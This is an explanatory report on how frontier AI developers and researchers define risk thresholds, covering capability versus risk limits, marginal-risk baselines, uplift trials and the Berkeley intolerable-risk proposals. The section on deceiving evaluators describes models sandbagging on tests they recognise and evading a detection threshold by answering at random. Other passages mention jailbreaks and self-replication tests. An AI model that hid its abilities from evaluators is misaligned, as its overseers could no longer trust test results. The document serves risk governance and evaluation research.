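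The UK government slightly overstated the result in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. In the statement itself, the ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals" for consideration before the Paris summit. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, so Zhipu.ai had made a commitment on thresholds that its own government had not matched.

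### What was done by the Paris summit

Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check, and most of the original signatories kept it, some only days before the summit. In March 2025 METR examined nine policies published since its first comparison, bringing the total to twelve. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, and the other two came from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the start-up Magic. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR described as similar but did not count among the twelve.

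| The 16 original signatories | Companies |
|---|---|
| On METR's list of published policies | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published a similar document, according to METR | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Not on METR's list | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

The deadline required little new from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies predated the summit. xAI met the deadline with a document marked as a draft. By 7 February 2025, the UK government had added more signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's own list still had the same twelve companies in December 2025.

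The promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risk cannot be brought below a threshold is much harder to assess. By the Paris summit, no signatory had announced that it was abandoning a model for this reason. Possibly no model had come close to a threshold, or the thresholds may have been too high or too vague to rule one out, but there was not enough public information to tell which.

The governments did less. The Paris summit's declaration contained no thresholds for frontier AI, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom, which had co-hosted the Seoul meeting, signed it. Raman and colleagues report that in January 2025 the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, and its partners had called on the summit to back up the companies' voluntary promises with concrete thresholds. The United States had acted alone in October 2024, when President Biden told federal agencies to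 identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI applications, but this did not set the shared threshold for developers that the ministers had discussed. In their paper, published in the month of the summit, Raman and colleagues found no common definition or scale for deciding which risks are intolerable, so they wrote a definition themselves.

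## Whether a threshold should measure risk or capability

The Seoul commitments let companies choose what their thresholds would measure, and the policies already in place all used capability thresholds. A month later, in June 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, pointed out that nobody knew whether these thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level. They found no company that had set a clear limit on the probability and severity of harm it would accept.

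### Three kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is a limit based on the amount of computing power used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. A developer can calculate the computing power before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it is only loosely related to danger, because better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer scrutiny.

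A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards or stop. One example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", which could be essential to someone trying to develop a biological weapon. The example comes from Meta and appears in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI.

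A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a release must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. British nuclear regulators' limits on deaths are also risk thresholds. The names can mislead, since OpenAI called the limits in its first framework "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do.

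### What a risk threshold has to specify

The billion-dollar limit is incomplete until a company decides which attacks it covers, and that decision affects how strict the number should be. US regulators once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which allowed about the same total risk. An AI company that applied the combined figure to each of three scenarios would roughly triple the total risk it permitted.

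The length of the period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a year may suit companies' planning, but a group might need several years to build a biological weapon, and a one-year limit would miss that harm. They think the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models globally. The limit also needs a rule for deciding which harms count as caused by the model. If only direct effects count, it covers the victims of an attacker who used the model but not workers who lose their jobs to AI.

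Someone also has to choose the acceptable level of risk, which can't simply be copied from another industry because industries disagree. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The alternative is to weigh costs against benefits. Maritime regulators have done this using company revenue to measure the benefit to society, but that measure would work badly for AI if much of its benefit came from scientific discoveries that never appear in the developer's revenue.

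Whoever sets a threshold must also decide how much margin to leave for error. A low threshold will sometimes block a safe model, and a high one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger safety margin where the harm is worse or harder to reverse.

### Why the estimates are the sticking point

Risk thresholds are attractive mainly because they address what people care about. A company can also express cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. If it sets a separate capability limit for each field, it may accept far more risk in one than in another without noticing. Fixing the risk limit in advance also makes it harder to rationalize the results as acceptable afterward. If a regulator sets only the risk limit, developers are free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

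Risk thresholds depend on estimates that Koessler and colleagues consider too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. One reason is that no single party has all the relevant knowledge. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attack and what is vulnerable.

A fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that one estimates the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to control the overall estimate, though the company would still choose the assessors unless a regulator intervened. The regulator might have to produce its own estimate to check the company's, which would take a lot of expertise.

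Another objection is that AI is like electricity, and nobody expects electricity suppliers to answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues partly agree, and would focus risk thresholds on single events that cause large-scale harm, especially when there is no other company that built a product on the model and could be held responsible instead. A further objection is that society will never agree on how much risk is acceptable. They reply that companies already make that choice whenever they release a model.

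They therefore distinguish two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can use it directly, by estimating each model's risk and comparing the estimate with the limit to decide whether to go ahead. It can also use the threshold indirectly, by working out beforehand which capability would push the risk over the limit and then testing its models for that capability. Koessler and colleagues favour the indirect use for now because capability tests give much less uncertain results. They would still let a direct estimate trigger a warning to the board or another round of testing, and would give such estimates more weight if they became more reliable.

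### From a risk limit to a capability limit

To derive a capability threshold, a developer starts with a risk limit and a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm. The developer then looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk reaches the limit. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a threshold allows a release to raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. The developer assumes that one group of novices attempts such an attack every five years, and that a group that makes the agent has a 10% chance of killing that many people. Without AI, novices have a 10% chance of fixing failed laboratory work and a 10% chance of completing all the other steps, so they have a 1% chance of making the agent. The AI model helps only with troubleshooting the failed laboratory work.

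- Permitted rise in the yearly probability of the attack: 0.0001
- Permitted rise in a group's chance of making the agent: 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points
- Highest permitted chance of making the agent: 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%
- Highest permitted success rate at troubleshooting: 1.5% ÷ 10% = 15%

The capability threshold is therefore a 15% success rate among novices who use the model on a harmless troubleshooting test. The developer can measure that, although it would need well over a thousand volunteers to reliably distinguish 15% from 10%.

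The same calculation gives a standard for safeguards, something the Seoul commitments lacked. If a new model raises the success rate to 60%, a group's chance of making the agent rises from 1% to 6%. This increase of five percentage points is ten times the permitted one. The developer could still release the model if its safeguards stopped nine in ten groups from getting this help.

The weak point is the assumption about how often groups attempt an attack. If they tried twice a year instead of once every five years, the capability threshold would fall from 15% to 10.5%. If they tried once in fifty years, it would rise to 60%. The developer no longer has to guess the number of attackers at each release, but the threshold still depends on that guess, which is now easier to overlook.

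### What a capability test leaves out

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts convened by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It agrees that capability tests are fairly simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating probability and severity. A developer can give a model a set of tasks and count how many it completes, and another laboratory can repeat the test. A risk estimate that multiplies five or six guesses about attackers can produce almost any answer.

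They also list weaknesses. A test establishes only the minimum a model can do, since better prompting or tools might bring out more. Models have uneven abilities, so one that fails a test of general biological skill might still be very good at the step an attacker finds hardest. The result also does not show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

A capability threshold also leaves out much of what determines the risk. Two equally capable models pose different risks if one developer sells access only to vetted laboratories and another lets anyone download the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a model's capabilities together with where it is deployed, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand an attack. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, and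 Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai. They conclude that developers who publish their weights should set stricter capability triggers, because they cannot monitor use or withdraw the model afterwards.

A threshold that leaves out these factors can be too strict as well as too lax. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, not how likely that was. If few people want to carry out an attack, or defences against it are strong, the capability may be less concerning. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when nobody has connected the capability to a specific way of causing harm.

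Caputo and colleagues would reverse the companies' usual order of preference. They would use estimates of probability and severity where possible, detailed scenarios where not, and capabilities alone only if neither works. They see cybersecurity as the best place to start, because organisations already report incidents and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise argues that quantified thresholds can be "defensible" and "testable". That is plausible for common crimes such as ransomware, but much less so for a kind of biological attack that has never happened, because a developer could test the assumptions about the model but hardly those about the attackers.

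### Harms that fit neither form

Discrimination is hard to express as either a risk threshold or a capability threshold. Even a weak model can treat a group unfairly when it screens job applicants. The harm also builds up over thousands of small decisions, so there is no single disaster whose probability a company could estimate. Koessler and colleagues say the same difficulty affects disinformation and disruption to society. They want developers and regulators to work out suitable measures for these harms and not to neglect them because deaths are easier to count.

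Caputo and colleagues describe damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as seemingly "inherently qualitative", and propose using scenarios instead of numbers. The full scenario would mark the highest tier of risk, and partial signs of it would mark lower tiers. In hiring, the highest tier might be a widely used model that shuts one group out of an occupation, and a lower tier might be an unexplained gap in a single employer's shortlists. This would give reviewers something to look for, but they could easily disagree about whether a gap was a partial sign of the scenario.

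The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that only a minority of companies' frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. The Frontier Model Forum considers the frameworks most useful for harms that are very large and could be sudden or irreversible, and says developers have broader policies for other risks. Most frameworks therefore omit these harms partly because they are hard to measure and partly because companies chose to focus the frameworks on catastrophes.

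Most frameworks cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. This risk is hard to quantify because the possible outcomes range from a nuisance to a disaster, and no historical record exists for estimating their probability.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Whichever form of threshold a company chooses, it often measures only marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with its model and the risk in some baseline situation without it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider this sensible in general. Researchers can compare how far novices get with and without a model, even though nobody can say with confidence how likely a biological attack is next year.

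The increase has to be measured in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Marginal risk is also a better measure for some dangers than for others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how often an attack would succeed without language models and then how much the models add to that, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Without advanced AI there is no risk of losing control, so all of that risk counts as added.

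Companies have used several baselines:

- **Internet search and other ordinary tools.** Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond what these already provide.
- **The world at a fixed date.** Anthropic, in the policy it had in mid-2025, compared a model before safeguards with what was available in 2023.
- **The company's own previous model.** This shows what has changed since the last release, but nothing about whether the last release was safe.
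- **Competitors' models.** Meta asked whether a model made possible something that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not.

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a marginal risk assessment. A chatbot may help a novice much more than a search engine does, but no more than a chatbot a rival released a month earlier. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call a baseline "pre-AI" if it leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming 2023 technology, and "post-AI" if it includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which they used.

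### How small increases add up

A post-AI baseline rises with every release. Suppose the yearly probability of a severe cyberattack was 1% in 2023, and developers accept any increase of up to 0.25 percentage points as small. Ten companies then release models one after another, each slightly more capable than the last, and each release adds 0.2 percentage points.

| Release | Yearly probability of attack | Increase over previous release | Increase over 2023 |
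|---|---|---|---|
| None (2023) | 1.0% | – | – |
| First | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Second | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Tenth | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

If each company compares its model with the previous one, all ten releases pass, even though the probability of an attack triples. The second release would have failed if measured against 2023. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Raman and colleagues regard it as a slippery slope and say developers should not compare a new model with every available model, because some lack sufficient safeguards and could do significant harm.

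The rule is also easy to evade. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that a developer can keep each increase small by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. In the example above, a model that added 0.4 points at once would fail, but two models that added 0.2 points each would pass. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this for one company, but ten companies could still each add the full amount allowed.

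A commenter on the post objected that risks from different developers do not simply add up. In the commenter's extreme example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first to build it determines the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted the correction. But the calculation also supports the author's complaint, because under a marginal test the third developer would count as almost harmless even though catastrophe was already very likely. When risks are small and independent, adding them is nearly right. For example, if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is just under 2%.

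### When equally capable models are freely available

The best argument for a post-AI baseline is that withholding a model may protect nobody. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. If a second company's model would give an attacker exactly the same help, withholding it or adding strict filters deprives legitimate users of a useful product without reducing the risk, because the attacker can use the published model instead. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a baseline fixed in 2023 could hold back careful developers while less careful ones carried on, and would ignore changes in the threat unrelated to AI. Several companies' policies now allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model without them.

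Williams and colleagues find the reasoning intuitive but point out that it assumes the attacker knows the unprotected model exists and can easily switch to it. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some skill to run, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. The reasoning also assumes that the two models are no more useful together than either is alone, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because models have different strengths.

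The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault reaches more people and hurts more of them, even though the first was already available.

Even for deliberate misuse, the company has to establish that its rival's model is as capable and less well protected. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, and rivals may keep their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure could easily overestimate the danger its rival has already created. Koessler and colleagues worried in 2024 that if companies also counted the models they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it assumed the others would.

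A fixed baseline does not solve the problem on its own, because one company can keep to it while other developers' releases raise the total risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name their baseline and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. They also recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which no developer can do alone.

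Williams and colleagues also doubt that the argument would always protect a company in court. They imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, because the other four took no precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five owners liable.

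## The Berkeley proposals for specific intolerable-risk thresholds, 2024 to 2025

Koessler and colleagues explained what a threshold has to specify but did not set one. In February 2025, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommended thresholds for eight kinds of risk. They call a risk intolerable if an AI model could severely harm public safety or human rights, cause severe inequality or economic loss, or change a society's values and norms in unwelcome ways. The cause may be deliberate misuse, a system failure, or an unintended chain of events.

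Their first draft, published in November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious people could exploit. Two workshops and a new draft of the EU's code of practice led them to think that the most likely serious harm would accumulate as AI systems in important fields put people out of work or discriminated against large groups. The final version therefore covers slow social damage as well as sudden attacks.

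This made the definition harder to apply. Nearly everyone agrees that a man-made pandemic would be terrible, but people disagree about which changes in values are unwelcome. Raman and colleagues accept that judgements of risk differ between countries and institutions, so they do not want companies to make these judgements alone.

### The eight thresholds

| Risk category | The risk is intolerable if a model... |
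|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | helps someone learn about, plan or carry out an attack substantially more than the internet, scientific papers and manuals do |
| Cyberattacks | can help create new or very sophisticated attacks, lets attackers change methods faster than defenders can respond, or exposes new kinds of target |
| Model autonomy | can do open-ended work that matters for improving AI models, copy itself or its weights elsewhere, help develop lethal autonomous weapons, or greatly speed up research in sensitive fields |
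| Persuasion and manipulation | makes fraud or the theft of secrets more effective than existing methods do, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Toxic content | produces illegal material on request, or has strong links to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
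| Discrimination | exceeds industry limits on bias and produces substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace many workers without adequate protection, such as a basic income, and so leave large groups in poverty |

Some of these thresholds are abilities that a developer can test for before release, while others, such as mass poverty or violence, are outcomes that appear only afterwards. Most have no numbers. Raman and colleagues suggest how to add them, for instance by calling misinformation intolerable when its reach grows by "x%", but they do not give a value for x. They describe the work as a template and say that they do not draw explicit red lines. Some of the thresholds would only trigger stronger risk management, not a halt.

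### Where to put the line

Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Evidence about rare catastrophes is scarce, and they would rather have a rough limit that errs towards safety than wait for a precise one. They distinguish three sizes of increase in risk: detectable, substantial and severe. A detectable increase should prompt more testing but should not count as intolerable, because developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for small effects. The threshold belongs at about the substantial level, which leaves a safety margin before the severe one. (The EU's code of practice later adopted safety margins too.)

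The Berkeley proposals recommend a wider margin for models with downloadable weights, since users can train such models further to add dangerous abilities. They suggest a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert.

The Berkeley proposals would also set some thresholds without giving credit for safeguards, because users can often remove these by further training or get round them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. Later evidence partly supports this approach. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But the effort required varied widely, from 10 minutes for an expert to break one system's biological safeguards to more than seven hours for those of a system released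 six months later. Ignoring safeguards is sensible for open-weight models, whose users can easily remove them, but it would overstate the risk from novices using the best-protected closed models.

Developers also have to decide how to handle uncertain results. A trial gives an average effect and a confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Raman and colleagues let developers compare either the average or the upper end of the interval with the limit, but say that developers should run a larger study if the interval includes the limit. Using the upper end is safer because small trials have wide intervals, so a company could not pass just by testing too few people to detect an effect.

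### How much help is too much

The case study on weapons is the most precise part of the proposals. It relies on uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a harmful task, or a safe substitute for one, when a model helps them. Researchers typically recruit people of similar skill and randomly assign them to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the model. Both groups do the same task, such as writing a plan, and experts grade the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores.

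Raman and colleagues would treat the risk as intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model did one of the following:

- raised the attacker's estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raised the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of the plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- closed at least half the gap between novices and experts, provided this came to at least 10 points.

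Suppose novices score 20 on a test and experts score 60. A model that raises the novices' score to 40 closes half the gap and crosses the limit, although the gain is only 20 points.

The size of a difference is separate from its statistical significance. A difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. If a model raised scores from 40 to 42 in a trial with thousands of people, the rise could be significant but would be too small to be intolerable under these rules. A trial with twenty people could easily miss a rise from 40 to 60.

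The 25-point figure follows a warning level that Anthropic used at the time, not a calculation of acceptable risk. In the invented example in the previous section, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on added risk meant that novices' success at troubleshooting could rise from 10% to 15%. The 25-point rule would allow anything below 35%. A success rate near 35% would add about 1 in 2,000 a year to the risk, five times the limit. Raman and colleagues call their thresholds conservative, but whether the 25-point threshold is conservative depends on how many people would attempt an attack, as it does in the example.

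### What the uplift trials found

Early trials found that AI models gave participants little help. In a RAND study of models from summer 2023, teams with a chatbot planned biological attacks no better than teams with only the internet. In January 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 raised biology PhDs' accuracy by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Those models are now obsolete, and trials of newer ones have found large gains on computer-based tasks but much smaller gains in laboratory work.

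Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several mid-2025 models did better than those without on seven of eight problem sets. For the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of the models' value lay in finding and explaining such papers. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

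*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from a laboratory trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. About half could use leading models with the safety filters switched off. Hardly anyone in either group finished the core sequence of tasks, but people with models got further at nearly every intermediate step and were somewhat better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

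Cyberattacks showed a similar pattern. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Most differences were not significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. The models helped most with getting novices started.

| Trial and task | Without model | With model | Difference in points |
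|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all problem sets | about 5% | about 17% | about 12 |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology problems | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, human pathogen problems | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 |
| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| Aguirre and colleagues, novices on the easiest attack | not given | not given | 18 |

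Whether these results exceed the Berkeley limits depends on which problems are counted. The result on the pathogen problems is above the 25-point limit. The result on the virology problems is not, but novices with models scored higher than the experts' 22.2%, more than closing the gap with experts. The average across all the problem sets is far below 25 points. Since the rules apply to any stage of an attack, the worst result should determine whether a limit has been exceeded, although an exam question is only a rough substitute for a stage.

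Whether the models pass on cell growing depends on how the developer treats uncertainty. The average difference is well below the limit, but a standard calculation from the published percentages gives a confidence interval of about −2 to +29 percentage points, and the models fail if the developer uses the upper end.

The core laboratory sequence shows a gap in the rules. Only 6.6% of people without models completed it, so a model could triple that rate, to about 20%, and still be under the 25-point limit. The comparison with experts might catch such a model, but the trial had no expert group. So few people succeeded that the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

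Experts had misjudged how hard the work would be. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts averaged 12% completion without models and 27% with them. This is a problem for the rule about an attacker's chance of success, because studies of written plans rely on experts' estimates of that chance.

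The laboratory trial also tested only how much the models helped novices. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so better users might gain more. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than basic competence. In UK AI Security Institute tests, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. The institute also says that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

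### Whether "substantial" can be measured

The largest of these trials, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested a pre-release model for Amazon with 527 people who had little scientific training. It used a different definition, under which uplift was "material" if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. The uplift had to appear both when the model helped write a plan from scratch and when it helped improve an existing one.

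Only the radiological plans met this standard. In all four fields, experts rated at least 19% of the plans written with the model as showing expert-level instruction, so good instructions did not reliably lead to materially better plans. The developer then added training examples aimed at the weakness and updated its content filter. The model was under the limits in a repeat of the test.

Raman and colleagues had given a 10% rise on one scale as an example of an effect that is detectable but too small to matter. Gupta and colleagues treat an effect of that size as material, which is stricter, but they also require statistical significance, which makes their test more lenient when results are uncertain. If a small trial produced an average gain of 20 points that was not statistically significant, they would find no material uplift, whereas a developer using the upper end of the confidence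 interval would have to investigate further. Uplift can be measured, but choosing a cut-off and deciding who benefits from uncertainty are judgements about acceptable risk.

Measuring it is also slow, and the result can depend on the comparison group. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that rigorous long trials do not fit companies' release schedules, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. It recommends running one every six months to check the faster tests. The rule about closing half the gap also needs a fair measure of expert performance. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological coding tasks, found that models matched or beat many of its human specialists, but warns that the format may have kept those specialists from showing their full ability. The result would also change if the baseline were another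 model, as in the small trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compared a new model with one already available.

### Deceiving evaluators, and misinformation

A model that recognises a test could sandbag (hide its real ability), which would make these results unreliable. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the ability to persistently deceive evaluators as intolerable in itself.

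The Berkeley researchers found no reliable way to detect deception directly, so they propose using a model's ability to tell testing from real use as a warning sign. They consider the risk intolerable once the model can do this correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, unless there is strong evidence that its goals are safe. They are much less confident in this number than in the general rule, and they admit that a deceptive model could stay below the threshold by answering at random.

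The test can also fail an honest model, because a model that recognises an artificial exam may still do its best. Clumsy exams are also easier to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report said that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but that its testers had not yet caught one doing so unprompted. Reaching sixty per cent is a better reason to distrust a model's other test results than to ban the model.

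The misinformation case study sets limits on how a model is used rather than on the model itself, because false advice about vaccines during a pandemic can injure the reader and prolong the outbreak, while false advice about house plants does little damage. Raman and colleagues combine the chance that a model produces falsehoods with how far the falsehoods would spread and how much harm they would do. They also want the model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. They would rule out using a model where its errors are hard to predict and the stakes are high, as in medical diagnosis.

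This is sensible, but it is closer to ordinary product regulation than to a limit on model development. Raman and colleagues themselves say that misinformation may not justify stopping development.

### Would any current model pass?

Raman and colleagues say that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Most of the eight thresholds do not meet this standard. A strict evaluator could conclude that nearly every leading model exceeds at least one of them. Any model that can be jailbroken into producing illegal content arguably "complies" with such requests. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested the first model able to complete some cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience, and that ability could count as enough expertise to assist a sophisticated attack.

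A lenient evaluator could pass the same models by relying on words such as "substantial" and "sufficient". The institute reported that models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves to other computers rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, but it thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The threshold does not specify which of these findings counts. The Berkeley centre later addressed this weakness for one category, cyber threats, by arguing for quantified limits.

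### Job loss and discrimination

It is also unclear whether a model's developer can be responsible for every threshold. The job-loss threshold depends on protections such as a basic income or shared ownership of AI, which governments would largely have to provide. The same model could therefore be tolerable in one country but not in another with less generous benefits. The developer also cannot know before release how many employers will use the model to replace staff.

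Developers can partly control discrimination. They can test a model for bias and correct its training, and any fault they leave in place may reappear in every product built on the model. But Raman and colleagues also want regular audits of outcomes, and suggest that the ratio between groups should typically be between 0.8 and 1.2. In hiring, the employer has the records needed for these audits and decides how much weight to give the model's advice.

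The proposals divide the work for harms that build up over time. Researchers and civil society would assess the damage, regulators would set the acceptable level, and developers would keep their models within it. Developers would remain responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophes. This division is reasonable, but it means the social thresholds serve more as proposals for governments than as limits a company could apply before a release.

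### Whether a benefit can justify an intolerable risk

Raman and colleagues say that intolerable risks are "absolute", and that no benefit excuses a failure to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. Regulators in other industries are less strict. HSE allows exceptions even in its unacceptable zone, and ONR's draft lets some old nuclear installations run above a limit for a time. Drug regulators approve some cancer treatments that kill a few patients, because the treatments save more. A stricter rule is easier to defend for biological attacks, because the victims, unlike these patients, could neither receive the benefit nor refuse the risk.

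The greater difficulty is within the proposals, which recommend that regulators weigh benefits against risks that are substantial but not yet intolerable, yet set the intolerable threshold at about the substantial level. The safety margin therefore takes up most of the range in which benefits were supposed to count. In HSE's scheme, much of that range would fall in the tolerable zone. An absolute ban makes sense for a severe risk of mass death, but is harder to defend for a 25-point gain on a test, which is only an early warning of such a risk.

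### The case for refusing a release

In June 2025 the same five researchers argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that the time to use such limits was near, because leading models were approaching their developers' own thresholds. As evidence, they cited Anthropic's recent decision to add protections to a new model as a precaution, and a Google model that had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. They wrote that because safeguards were often too weak to be the only defence, a company's plan for what to do when a model reached a threshold had to include not releasing it.

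Newman and colleagues did not name a model that a developer should already have withheld, and an early-warning level is by design lower than the threshold itself. Their stronger argument was that governments, academics and civil society should help set the limits as well as check compliance, as outside bodies already do for food and medicines. Google had set its threshold and judged its model against it on its own.

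In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts thought third parties should set intolerable-risk thresholds, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses one.

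## Estimating whether residual risk is below the limit, 2025 to 2026

A company that promises to withhold a model when its residual risk is too high has to estimate that risk. It can test what the model can do and how often the safeguards fail, but neither result is a probability of harm. In 2025 and early 2026, several research groups proposed ways to turn such results into a figure that a developer could compare with a limit.

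### Matching controls to risks

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by people at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They start with the limit, asking each developer to state a risk tolerance, defined as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. They think regulators should set this tolerance, but want developers to write down their own until that happens. Developers that don't are still setting a tolerance through their choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see what it is.

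One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This would be very loose as a real limit. It is 500 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident at a single industrial site that kills 50 or more people, although damage to infrastructure might not kill anyone.

The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example by the model's score on a test of hacking skill or the amount of cybercrime that involves AI. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the number of conversations each month in which users jailbreak the model. When a risk indicator reaches a given level, the matching control indicator must meet its own target. If the controls can't meet that target, the developer pauses development until they can.

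Campos and colleagues illustrate the rule with a fictional case. A model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Its developer must then protect the weights to level 3 on a scale of security against theft, so that the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1%.

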